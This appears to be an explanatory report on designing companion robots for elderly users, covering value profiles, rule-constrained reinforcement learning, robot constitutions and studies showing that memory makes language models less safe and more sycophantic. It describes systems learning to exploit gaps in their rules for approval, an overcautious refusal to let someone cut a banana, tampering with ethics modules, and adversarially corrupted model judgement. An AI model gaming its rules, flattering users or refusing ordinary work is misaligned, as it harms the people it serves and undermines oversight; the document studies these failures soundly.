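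Finally, the system monitors itself, regularly reports whether it is working properly, tells the user about faults and turns itself off if there is a serious safety problem. Turning off carries its own risks in a home where nobody else would notice a fall, so the robot should first alert someone who can take over. Self-monitoring also may not reveal a bad profile, because a robot that is working properly can still be wrong about its owner.

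### Why ask openly?

Misselhorn gives two reasons for asking the user to work through scenarios rather than having the robot silently infer her values. First, the scenarios require the user to exercise her own moral judgement. This answers a worry from Kant's moral philosophy that people who hand moral decisions to machines give up part of their autonomy, and Misselhorn thinks it justifies a somewhat cumbersome procedure. Second, a robot that learns values by watching may have to invade the user's privacy to discover how much she cares about it.

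Another advantage of explicit choices is that they leave a record. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, ask designers to translate abstract values into concrete requirements that others can trace back to those values. If Mrs Adler's robot keeps quiet when she sits still for an hour, her daughter should be able to find the scenario in which Mrs Adler chose this.

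A user's answers to scenarios are only about imagined situations. A reviewer of Misselhorn's 2019 paper suggested that people might judge a scenario differently depending on whether it involves themselves or others, which Misselhorn treats as an open empirical question. It makes sense for a companion robot's scenarios to involve the user herself, because the robot needs to know how she wants to be treated.

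### A refusal that turns on one number

The milder antibiotic case, a refusal on religious grounds, shows how much can depend on a small difference in the profile. These are Misselhorn's scores again:

| Action | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Keep persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The threshold calculation below is an addition to her work, not part of it. Let *a*, *n* and *b* be the weights that the patient gives to autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, and let them sum to 1, so that *n* + *b* = 1 − *a*. The totals are then:

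Accept: 2*a* − *n* − *b* = 2*a* − (1 − *a*) = 3*a* − 1

Persuade: −*a* + *n* + *b* = −*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 − 2*a*

The robot accepts the refusal if 3*a* − 1 is greater than 1 − 2*a*, which is true when *a* is greater than 0.4. How the remaining weight is divided between the other two duties does not matter, because their scores are the same.

If the robot estimates *a* at 0.42, accepting scores 0.26 and persuading scores 0.16. At 0.38, accepting scores 0.14 and persuading scores 0.24. The patient and her beliefs are the same in both cases, but an error of 0.04 in the estimate determines whether the robot drops the subject or argues with her about her religion.

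The threshold also changes with the scores. If the robot doubts that the refusal is fully autonomous, accepting it scores only +1 for autonomy, and the threshold rises to 0.5. If instead the harm and benefit scores double because the infection could kill her, the threshold rises to about 0.57. For a patient with a weight of 0.45, the robot would accept a refusal of the milder treatment if it judged that she understood it, but not if it had doubts. If those doubts were mistaken, the robot would wrongly fail to accept her refusal even with a perfect estimate of her weights.

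A robot can use the same arithmetic to learn from Mrs Adler's answers to scenarios. If she says that it should accept her refusal in the mild case, her weight on autonomy must be above 0.4. If she wants it to keep trying when her life is at risk, the weight must be below 0.57. A robot that stored only the midpoint of this range would have no record of how uncertain its estimate is.

The robot should ask her when the range includes the threshold for a decision. For example, if it estimates her weight on autonomy at 0.37 to 0.47 and the threshold lies in between, it could say, "You've decided against the antibiotic. Would you like me to mention it again?" Her answer is better evidence about this decision than any general weight, and the robot can store it as a wish about this one medicine. But it should not ask every few hours, because repeated asking is another way of persuading her. Asking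 fails if she is unconscious or if delay is dangerous, so she and her carers need to agree beforehand on what the robot will do in those cases.

### Four ways to learn a profile

Besides scenarios, the robot could learn from the user's corrections, her behaviour or what she says in conversation.

| Method | Burden on the user | Typical error | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | High at first, then low | She chooses differently in real life | Low, since she decides what to answer |
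| Corrections | Small each time, but never finished | Contradictory corrections, or none where she did not notice the mistake | Moderate, since the robot keeps a record of her objections |
| Observed behaviour | Almost none | Habit, pain or mood passes for a value | High, since the robot has to watch her and may record visitors |
| Conversation | Low | A joke or complaint passes for a settled view | High, since talk is intimate and includes other people |

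These ratings rest on reasoning, much of it from a conceptual analysis by Andriella and colleagues. They note that human feedback can be contradictory and change over time, and that it is unclear whether people stay willing to give it. They also call cues such as gaze, hesitation and closeness highly ambiguous. Privacy is a concern because someone may agree to a microphone without realising what a system can infer by combining months of recordings, and people may disclose more and more to a robot they regard as a companion.

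The Utilibot, a design by Christopher Cloos, learns about its user partly by observation. She fills in a detailed medical questionnaire, a device such as a smart watch measures her pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, and sensors monitor the home. The system learns how changes in her surroundings affect her body, and it could recognise an approaching heart attack or stroke early. Misselhorn objects that the proposal never raises privacy. The robot also learns little about its user's values from these measurements. It may learn from a raised pulse that climbing the stairs strains Mrs Adler's heart, but not whether she thinks sleeping in her own bedroom is worth the strain.

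A sensible combination would begin with a short set of scenarios and then rely on corrections. The robot could use behaviour and conversation as reasons to ask a question, but not to change the weights directly. If Mrs Adler has ignored the walking reminder for three weeks, the robot can ask whether she wants to keep it. Answering takes her a few seconds, and the robot can then follow her explicit choice instead of guessing.

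### How a profile goes wrong

In the early weeks the robot has little evidence about its owner, and it may fill the gaps with assumptions about people of her age, sex or culture. Dignum and colleagues trace part of the problem to everyday mental shortcuts. These get into the data, where they can reinforce misconceptions, and a learning algorithm picks them up like any other pattern. A robot that assumed women of 82 put safety first might start Mrs Adler at 0.35 for autonomy and argue with her from the first day. It would do better to start with a wide range of possible weights and ask her.

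A profile can also become hard to correct. Andriella and colleagues describe systems that focus on behaviour that fits their existing estimate and discount the rest. Suppose the robot has concluded that Mrs Adler dislikes company. It stops suggesting visits, so she never accepts one, which seems to confirm the conclusion. The robot's performance measures will not reveal the mistake, because its predictions are accurate and its confidence is rising. To test the conclusion, the robot has to offer her a visit now and then despite the profile, and someone outside the system has to check whether the profile still allows for a range of behaviour.

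Estimates also become outdated. As one remedy, Andriella and colleagues discuss making old evidence count for less over time or deleting it selectively. This suits what the robot has inferred better than what the person has explicitly said. If Mrs Adler once said clearly that no hospital may have her data, she should not lose that protection because she hasn't repeated it for two years. The robot can ask whether she still means it, but it should follow her statement until she says otherwise.

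The robot may also mistake a passing mood for a value. Pontier and colleagues built a computer model in which a choice depends on morality, the action's expected usefulness to the person and its expected emotional effect. They tested it on 153 people who estimated how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. After tuning on half of the sample, the full model predicted the other half's choices better than versions that used only the moral, the rational or the emotional factors. This suggests that a robot would misjudge a person if it attributed all her choices to her moral values, although the study concerned crime, which is very different from medication, and predicted other people's answers rather than the same person's choices a year later.

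A small error of this kind is enough to cross a threshold. Suppose the robot adds 0.01 to Mrs Adler's weight on autonomy whenever she snaps at a reminder. If a toothache makes her snap on three mornings, the weight rises from 0.38 to 0.41, and the robot gives up on medicines it would have urged her to take the week before. The robot should wait for a pattern that lasts through good days and bad ones, then check with her before changing anything.

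### Can weights capture a moral outlook?

Some philosophers would reject the idea of a value profile. Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy deny that moral judgement consists in applying principles to cases. On one version of their view, a good person perceives what matters in a situation, much as they would see a shape or a colour. Mrs Adler may want her illness kept from a neighbour, told to her sister and discussed freely with her priest. A single weight on privacy cannot express this. The frame problem, a long-standing puzzle in AI, adds to the difficulty because any new information might turn out to be relevant. Misselhorn cites Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who argue from this that general principles without exceptions cannot capture all of morality.

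Particularists are not the only ones who doubt weights. Anderson and colleagues thought linear weights too limited to express how duties relate to one another, and their own rule supports this. When a refusal is fully autonomous and will probably be fatal, accepting it scores 3 points higher on autonomy than persuading (+2 against −1) and, if the harm scores mirror each other, 4 points lower on harm (−2 against +2). Accepting is correct under the rule, so autonomy must weigh at least a third more than harm. When a refusal is not fully autonomous and risks only moderate harm, accepting it scores 2 points higher on autonomy and 2 points lower on harm. Persuading is correct in this case, so harm must weigh more than autonomy. No set of weights can satisfy both requirements.

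A designer who agrees with the Andersons about the first patient therefore has to protect him by other means, for instance by not allowing the robot to persuade him further once he has clearly made an informed refusal. It also helps to score autonomy in a better way. Pontier and colleagues calculate a person's capacity for a meaningful choice by multiplying her information, her cognitive functioning and her reflection, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A zero for any of the three makes the product zero, so a refusal doesn't count as an autonomous choice if the person has no idea what the medicine does. In simulations of Dutch legal cases, the system's decisions matched the judges' verdicts.

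Misselhorn concedes to the particularist that a general solver of moral problems may be impossible, but argues that a system for one domain needs only a partial set of principles. This is convincing for medicines, falls and monitoring, because the same few conflicts recur, scenarios can cover most of them, and the user can correct the robot when an exception arises. It is much less convincing for a companion robot that will discuss anything, from a quarrel with a sister to a change in a will. Such a robot should use the value profile only for the kinds of decision that the scenarios covered, and ask the user about any others.

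An accurate profile can do harm too. Andriella and colleagues warn of dehumanisation, in which a system treats its abstract model as if it were the person, though they acknowledge that direct evidence of this in human-robot interaction is limited. If Mrs Adler, who has shown no interest in religion for years, asks to see a priest, the robot should not hesitate just because her profile makes the request improbable. Misselhorn intends the avatar to decide only when its user cannot. As long as Mrs Adler can say what she wants, the robot should use her answer instead of its estimate.

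## Keeping the learning process inside fixed moral limits

Besides asking its owner questions, a robot can learn from how she reacts. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher rewards. Someone has to decide what to reward, and for a companion robot the owner's approval is the easiest thing to measure.

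Mrs Adler's reminders show the danger. The numbers here are invented. When a dose is due, she thanks the robot for 30% of its reminders and 80% of its silences. If a thank-you counts as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0, the average reward is 0.3 for a reminder and 0.8 for silence. After the robot had tried each option ten times and been thanked at exactly these rates, Thompson sampling, a common learning method explained below, would choose a reminder only about 1.5% of the time. With one dose a day, the trials would take 20 days, ten of them without a reminder, and after that Mrs Adler would get almost no reminders.

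A designer could add a soft penalty that reduces the reward whenever the robot stays silent about a dose. A penalty of 0.4 doesn't change its behaviour, because silence still earns 0.4, more than a reminder does. A penalty of 0.6 cuts the value of silence to 0.2, so the robot reminds her again. But if she has a bad month and thanks it for only 10% of reminders, the robot returns to silence. A penalty above 1 would always be enough here, since average approval for the two options can't differ by more than 1. The difference can exceed 1, however, if the robot also counts future approval, because one unwelcome reminder might lose it a week of friendly conversation.

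By contrast, a hard rule requires the robot to remind her about the tablet if a dose is due, missing it would be dangerous, and the robot has no evidence that she has taken it. Her thanks can then influence only how it reminds her. If she thanks it more often for reminders over coffee than for reminders at her bedside, it can learn to wait until she is having coffee.

### Limits learned from examples

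*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) gives the algorithm behind the film recommender that Rossi and Mattei describe. The algorithm addresses a contextual bandit problem, named after the casino slot machines known as one-armed bandits. At each step the system receives a context, such as a description of a film or a patient, and picks one of several actions. It gets the reward for that action alone, so it has to balance experimenting against repeating what has worked. Thompson sampling does this by keeping a range of plausible values for each action. It draws a value at random from each range, takes the action with the highest draw and updates that action's range with the result.

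The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the system picks actions and a teacher tells it whether each one is allowed, so that it learns to predict what the teacher would permit. In the second, the system earns rewards and gets no further feedback about what is allowed. It scores each action by the formula

σ × predicted reward + (1 − σ) × predicted permission

and takes the action with the highest score. The designer sets σ, from 0 (only the teacher's examples count) to 1 (only the rewards count).

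For the main test, the researchers took real film ratings and added invented ages for the viewers and invented rules about which genres suited which age group. After 50,000 randomly chosen examples from the teacher, the system made another 50,000 recommendations. These are the average numbers of forbidden ones over five runs:

| σ | Forbidden recommendations out of 50,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 |
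| 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 2,582 |
| 1.00 | 27,541 |

Obeying the learned rules reduced the system's reward only slightly. With σ at 0.25, the system fell short of the best possible reward by 0.245 per recommendation, compared with 0.222 for a system that had the exact rules from the start and never broke them.

When the system used Thompson sampling to pick its own examples, it made 349 forbidden recommendations at σ = 0.25 instead of 7. A likely reason is that it kept choosing actions it already predicted the teacher would allow, so its examples included fewer forbidden ones. The number of examples is also a problem for a household, since Mrs Adler's daughter would need almost 14 years to supply 50,000 at ten a day.

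In a second test, the system used patient records to choose doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The researchers invented a condition under which patients should get none, because the drug would badly reduce their quality of life. The system was rewarded for choosing the correct dose, so this rule conflicted directly with the reward. With σ at 0.25, the system still broke the rule about 75 times in every 1,000 decisions. That rate would be unacceptable for a robot handing out medicines, though no real patient received a dose.

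Balakrishnan and colleagues prove upper bounds on regret, which is how far the system's total reward falls below that of the best policy. They do not prove a limit on how many forbidden actions the system takes.

Suppose the teacher's examples have taught Mrs Adler's robot to predict a permission value of 1 for a reminder and 0 for silence. With σ at 0.5, the reminder scores 0.65 and silence scores 0.4, so the robot reminds her. But if the examples mostly covered other medicines, the robot might be less sure and predict only 0.6 for the reminder and 0.4 for silence. The reminder then scores 0.45 and silence scores 0.6, so the robot stops reminding her, even though nobody has changed σ or told it that silence is acceptable.

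### A checker that removes forbidden actions

The alternative is to keep the rules outside the learner. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, place a program they call a normative supervisor between the part of a system that observes its surroundings and the part that chooses what to do. At every step:

1. The system passes the supervisor a description of the situation and a list of possible actions.
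2. The supervisor translates these into logical statements and adds the rules that apply.
3. A theorem prover works out which actions the rules forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
4. The learner picks the action it expects to earn most from those that remain.
5. If nothing remains, the supervisor offers the "lesser evil", the action that breaks the fewest rules, and records what happened.

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. It also needs rules that connect a general prohibition to particular actions. For a robot in Mrs Adler's home, one such rule might be that starting a film counts as neglecting a dose if the dose is due and she hasn't been told.

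Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player normally earns points by eating ghosts while they are "scared", and the researchers forbade this. An agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate 1.74 per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it. It won about 91% of its games either way. The theorem prover usually needed about a thousandth of a second per decision, but a home has far more rules and facts than Pac-Man.

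The agent is guaranteed to take a permitted action, regardless of reward, whenever one exists under the supervisor's description of the situation. However, the supervisor does not look ahead, so it cannot keep the agent out of positions where every move breaks a rule. Almost all the remaining violations came from games in which scared ghosts had trapped Pac-Man on both sides.

The learner can even make such positions more common. In one variant, once Pac-Man had been forced to eat a ghost, the rules let it eat more for the rest of the game. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, roughly twice as many as under the plain ban. According to the researchers, the extra points taught it to play in ways that led to forced violations. Similarly, if a home robot is allowed to drop a reminder when Mrs Adler is upset, and is thanked for staying silent, it could learn to raise the subject in ways that upset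 her. Neufeld and colleagues suggest withholding the reward for anything that results from a violation.

Later work also tries to teach the learner about the rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) moved the checking into training, so the learner was punished for each violation. According to AIhub, a later penalty system needed trial and error to set the size of the penalties, and retraining whenever the rules changed. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extend that approach to neural networks, which can handle much larger environments. They punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, because an agent rewarded for complying may prolong a task to collect more rewards.

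Training with penalties can help a system avoid traps, but it has the same weakness as Mrs Adler's soft penalty, since enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. A companion robot should therefore have both penalties during training and a checker that removes forbidden actions before the robot acts.

### Written rules for a robot run by a language model

Designers cannot easily write logical rules for everything that can happen in a kitchen. If a language model plans the robot's actions, they can instead write the rules in ordinary English and include them before every request to the model. Anthropic developed this idea, called constitutional AI, for text systems, and researchers had already written a constitution for a robot by hand. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses models to write the rules as well.

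The method starts with a photograph of an ordinary home or office. A model that handles both images and text suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then proposes good and bad instructions for the scene, along with a rule against the bad ones. A merging step combines thousands of these rules into a constitution, leaving out duplicates and any that introduce ethical conflicts. An amending step looks for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and rewrites the rule to cover them. To check an instruction, the model receives the finished constitution and answers whether the instruction violates it. It can also give its reason, cite the rule and propose a safer instruction.

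The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also released a benchmark called ASIMOV. It includes questions based on altered photographs, on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals and on invented dilemmas. The score is how often the model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The researchers also ran a hostile version in which the model was told to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced:

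| Constitution | Normal | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The 128-rule constitution has the best average, 84.3%, which is the study's headline figure, but the two-line constitution does slightly better in normal use. The 128 rules help mainly when something has corrupted the model's judgement, because detailed rules leave less to that judgement. They run to about 300,000 characters, which slows the system down and is more than most owners or inspectors would read. The 32-rule version is about 24 times shorter and averages 82.3%.

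Even in the best of these results, roughly one answer in nine is wrong. Some of those may be reasonable disagreements, but this approach offers no guarantee like the supervisor's, and Sermanet and colleagues advise against using their constitutions where people need a guarantee. The mistakes can also be odd. In a live demonstration over video, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile objects.

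In a smaller test, Sermanet and colleagues assumed that an attacker had tricked the model controlling a car into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. A second copy of the model then checked the command. It caught 71.4% of the dangerous commands without a constitution or any special prompting, and all of them with some of the constitutions. The test covered only seven driving situations, and no robot or car moved in any of these experiments. Still, the results suggest that a separate check can help even if its rules are simple.

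### What the robot cannot see

All these designs apply rules to a description of the world. In Pac-Man, the supervisor receives the exact position of every ghost. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler likewise assume that something else has correctly labelled each situation, which they admit would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to deliver the cake on its back, when the package is actually a bomb. If the robot has only text to go on, no constitution could help it avoid delivering the bomb.

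Small errors matter in a home because the same situation comes up so often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Mrs Adler has two doses a day and takes 90% of them without help, and that the robot judges correctly 95% of the time whether she has taken a tablet. Even if it followed the hard rule against missed doses every time, over a year it would say nothing about roughly four missed doses because it wrongly concluded she had taken them. About 33 times, it would tell her to take a tablet she had already taken, which could lead her to take a double dose.

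The robot should therefore ask whether she has taken the tablet before suggesting that she take it. A dispenser that counts tablets would give it better evidence than a camera. The robot's rules also need to treat "not sure" as a separate case from yes and no.

### Conflicts and gaps

Generated constitutions contain rules that conflict, like the laws in Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, in which a robot circles a pool of fuel because one law orders it to fetch the fuel and another orders it to avoid danger. One constitution in Sermanet and colleagues' paper requires the robot to respect people's privacy, report safety hazards to the authorities and obtain consent before doing anything. If Mrs Adler falls and asks the robot to keep it secret, these rules conflict. If she is unconscious, the consent rule would forbid the robot to call for help. The language model has to decide what to do when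 the situation arises, and it may decide differently next time.

A logical supervisor can use priorities its designers set in advance. Where they have set none, counting broken rules is a poor substitute. Suppose calling an ambulance at night would break one rule about noise and another about sharing information, while doing nothing would break only the rule about getting help. A supervisor that counts broken rules would choose to do nothing, even though that is far worse. Its choice would also reverse if someone split the rule about getting help into three.

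Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler point out that if an agent ranks its rules strictly and cannot avoid some risk of breaking the top one, it may ignore everything else to reduce that risk slightly. A robot that put preventing falls above all else might discourage Mrs Adler from ever leaving her chair. Neufeld and colleagues therefore let a large improvement on a less important rule outweigh a very small loss on a more important one. This is sensible for most of the robot's conduct, but it should not apply to the few limits that designers intend to be absolute.

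Designers also need rules for what happens after a violation. In one Pac-Man variant, if the agent could not avoid eating a ghost, it had to do so while standing still. A companion robot that has failed to mention a dose needs a similar rule. For example, it would have to tell Mrs Adler or her carer, and could not suggest a late tablet until it had checked that this was safe.

Missing rules are harder to deal with because nobody notices them until something goes wrong. In a version of Pac-Man that protected only the blue ghost, the agent still ate it without breaking any rule. The agent and the ghost had moved at the same moment onto the square with the pellet that makes ghosts scared. The ban had not applied when the agent chose its move.

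A robot that learns from approval can come to exploit gaps in its rules without anyone intending it. For example, a rule may require the robot to warn Mrs Adler about every dangerous dose without specifying how loudly. If she never complains about warnings she can't hear, the robot may learn to give them while her hearing aid is out. The rule should require her to acknowledge each warning and specify what the robot does if she doesn't.

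Adding exceptions as problems appear can make a set of rules better or worse. In the ASIMOV tests, five rounds of amendments raised the average score of one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Someone has to test each change against the old cases as well as the one that prompted it.

### Where rigid rules do harm

Too many hard rules can make a robot useless or cruel. When Neufeld and colleagues declared whole regions of the maze dangerous, Pac-Man followed the rule and lost every game, because it needed the food in those regions to win. They then banned only the squares holding the special pellets, which it did not need, but it still won just 14% of its games. Part of the reason was that the learner had no information about the ban, so it kept ranking a blocked move first, and its second choice was sometimes to stand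 still. Similarly, a home robot might fall silent when its top-ranked reply is forbidden, even if it ought to say something else.

Medication is a good argument for softer limits. Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot must both obey the resident and report skipped doses, so if she tells it not to report her, it has to break one of these rules. Reporting a single missed vitamin tablet would damage her trust for almost no benefit. So before it bends a rule, their system estimates how each response would affect her wellbeing and autonomy. The expected harm to her wellbeing grows with the importance of the medicine and the number of doses she has missed in a row, while each further reminder takes away more of her autonomy.

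This flexibility suits harms that build up slowly, can still be reversed and fall mainly on Mrs Adler. It also needs a stopping point. Ramanayake and Nallur note that a robot that keeps choosing to remind the resident again ends up only logging the missed dose. For a dangerous medicine, a hard rule could require the robot to give one clear reminder of each dose and to call an agreed person after a set number of missed doses. The robot could then learn how to word the reminder and whether a second one is welcome.

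Even a rule that protects people from immediate danger may need an exception. A robot that must never open the front door to a stranger would keep paramedics out. The exception has to be part of the rule from the start, with a reliable way to recognise a paramedic, because the robot should not be deciding during an emergency whether its limits apply.

### Who can change the rules

Keeping the rules separate from the learner makes them easy to inspect and correct, but also easy to sabotage. Neufeld and colleagues turned their "vegan" Pac-Man into a "vegetarian" one without retraining it, by removing the rule that protected the orange ghost. It then ate about 0.8 orange ghosts per game. The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield have warned that if an ethical module can be changed, someone can change it for bad purposes. In Mrs Adler's home, a relative who wanted her money might delete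 the rule against passing on her private conversations, and the robot would otherwise behave as before.

The usual reply is to protect the module from change. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, and also checks the robot's replies to its user. It would have its own fixed instructions and safeguards against tampering, so an attacker who fooled the main system would still have to get past it. They have not built the complete system, and their hostile test does not address Vanderelst and Winfield's concern either, because it corrupts the model's judgement but leaves the constitution intact.

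Sermanet and colleagues also want people to be able to add and remove rules to suit their homes, which conflicts with locking the module. The robot could therefore store the household's agreed settings separately from the fixed limits. Only changes to the limits would need approval from the manufacturer and an independent body. Because the manufacturer may want to weaken the limits, an inspector should be able to read the rules on Mrs Adler's robot and compare them with a published copy.

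## How memory and long conversation weaken a language model's judgement

A written rule works only if the language model applying it interprets each request correctly, and what a robot remembers about its owner can change that interpretation. Almost all the evidence for this comes from text systems with no body, camera or home, except for a consumer group's tests of talking toys.

### What memory does to a request

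Talking to Mrs Adler does not change the language model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. When she speaks, the memory system retrieves stored entries that resemble what she said, and the model uses both those entries and her new words to write a reply. The model can answer the same question differently on Monday and Friday because Friday's input includes an extra sentence about her.

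*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives each piece of text while composing a reply. Even after adjusting for length, memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to what produced an answer. But the memory systems also tended to supply something even when the question had no connection with the user's past, so a robot asked for the capital of Peru may also be given a memory about Mrs Adler's bad hip.

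### Harmless memories and harmful requests

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary memories make a model less safe. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, gives ten invented users long histories of harmless talk about hobbies, work and plans. The researchers put 750 harmful requests to five models, first without memory and then with each of five memory systems, which supplied three memories per request. The requests covered eight areas, including self-harm, medical advice and financial crime. An automatic judge counted a reply as harmful if it accepted the request and gave usable help. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96.3% of 160 sampled replies.

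| Model | Harmful replies without memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

Every memory system raised every model's average rate of harmful replies. The smallest relative increase was 15.8% (3.7 percentage points), for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, and the largest was 243.7% (21.9 points), for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful replies about self-harm rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%, which is a serious increase, though not all the requests are this grave, and one only asks why the president is so stupid.

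Some categories showed no increase. GPT-4o-mini gave slightly fewer harmful replies about abuse with four of the five memory systems. It also leaked less private information with four of them, though the histories contained no addresses or phone numbers. When the researchers added invented ones, GPT-4o's failures on privacy requests with A-Mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%.

Guo and colleagues call the mechanism intent legitimation. A true and harmless memory suggests an innocent reason for a request, so the model helps with something it would otherwise have refused. In their example, a user called Audrey often talks about hiking, and the model treats a malicious request as a question about campfires. Similarly, if Mrs Adler has complained for months of sleeping badly and then asks how many sleeping pills she could take at once, her robot may treat this as a question about sleep.

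Two further results support this explanation. The researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as illness, loneliness or money trouble, to some users' histories. Harmful replies rose mainly when the theme matched the request, and stayed level or fell when it did not, which is hard to explain if extra text simply confuses the model. The researchers also examined the internal representations of Qwen3-8B and found that adding memories to a harmful request moved its representation closer to those of harmless requests. They did this analysis with only one small model and one memory system.

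Harmful replies also became more common when the model received more memories. With LDAgent, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful replies to 25.1% of requests when it received one memory and 31.2% when it received ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to the usual three memories raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6%. A companion robot is likely to have both a long history with its user and a profile of them.

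Guo and colleagues conclude that detailed memories reduce safety more than abstract ones, and that Mem0, which stores condensed facts, reduces it least. Their figures support this for four of the five models. With GPT-4o, however, A-Mem, which keeps detailed memories, had the lowest rate, at 24.5% against 27.1% for Mem0. A-Mem was also the worst of the five systems for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. A manufacturer therefore needs to test the safety of a memory design on the model the robot will use, and test it again after replacing the model.

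The researchers also rewrote the harmful requests to suit each user's life. On these requests, Qwen3-235B's average rate of harmful replies was 11.4% without memory and 25.4% with it. One user, Deborah, has lost close family and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support. She received harmful replies to 15.8% of her requests without memory and 40.8% with MemOS. For Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routine, the rate was 6.6% without memory and 15.9% with MemOS. GPT-4o-mini showed no average increase for Evan. Two invented users are too few to establish a pattern, but Deborah resembles the lonely customers for whom companies build companion robots.

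### Taking the user's side

Few of Mrs Adler's requests will be harmful in PS-Bench's sense. The robot is more likely to fail by agreeing with her when it should not.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from a web forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault by the user. The models answered first without context, then with a student's real conversations, and finally with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

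| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, the profiles had more effect than the conversations they summarised. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that accompanied each profile may have mattered more than the profile's contents. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models, so part of the effect had nothing to do with the user. Memory did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic, although the model found no fault with the user in 41% of replies even without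 any context.

The robot should often agree with its user, for example when Mrs Adler says that her soup is cold and it is. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore labelled whether each of 3,298 messages made a claim that deserved agreement, and counted only inappropriate agreement. They wrote the messages to suit invented users and tested them on 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect.

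The profile's effect weakened as more text separated it from the request. It raised agreement by 3.87 points after 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of mathematics, science and coding, and by 1.82 points after a personal conversation of the same length. Without any profile, the personal conversation raised agreement by about two points, even when it came from a different invented user, while the technical text lowered it by 1.45 points. A companion robot would not benefit from the weakening if its memory system inserted the profile again beside every request.

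The models wrongly agreed much more often with users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement. Without any profile or conversation, the average rate of wrong agreement was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for those most open to it. Adding a profile raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, whether the stakes were medium or high.

Hu and colleagues asked models 100 questions about moral and social disputes, each written to tempt the model to take the user's side. A score of 100 means that the model fully resisted. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 without memory and between 43.4 and 51.0 with memory, depending on which of four memory systems it used. Qwen3-32B fell from 94.0 to between 49.8 and 60.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 87.8 to between 56.2 and 67.0. GPT-4o-mini also became worse at rejecting false memories, such as a user's reference to an event that is not in the stored history,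 and its score on those questions fell from about 68 to between 22 and 27. Because the questions were written to tempt the models, the scores do not measure how often a model would take the user's side in ordinary conversation.

### Long conversations

Even without stored memories, a model's behaviour can change during a single conversation. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant by default, and researchers call a gradual departure from that character persona drift. Persona drift is different from drift in moral behaviour, because a model could adopt a more poetic voice and still act well. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an older model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

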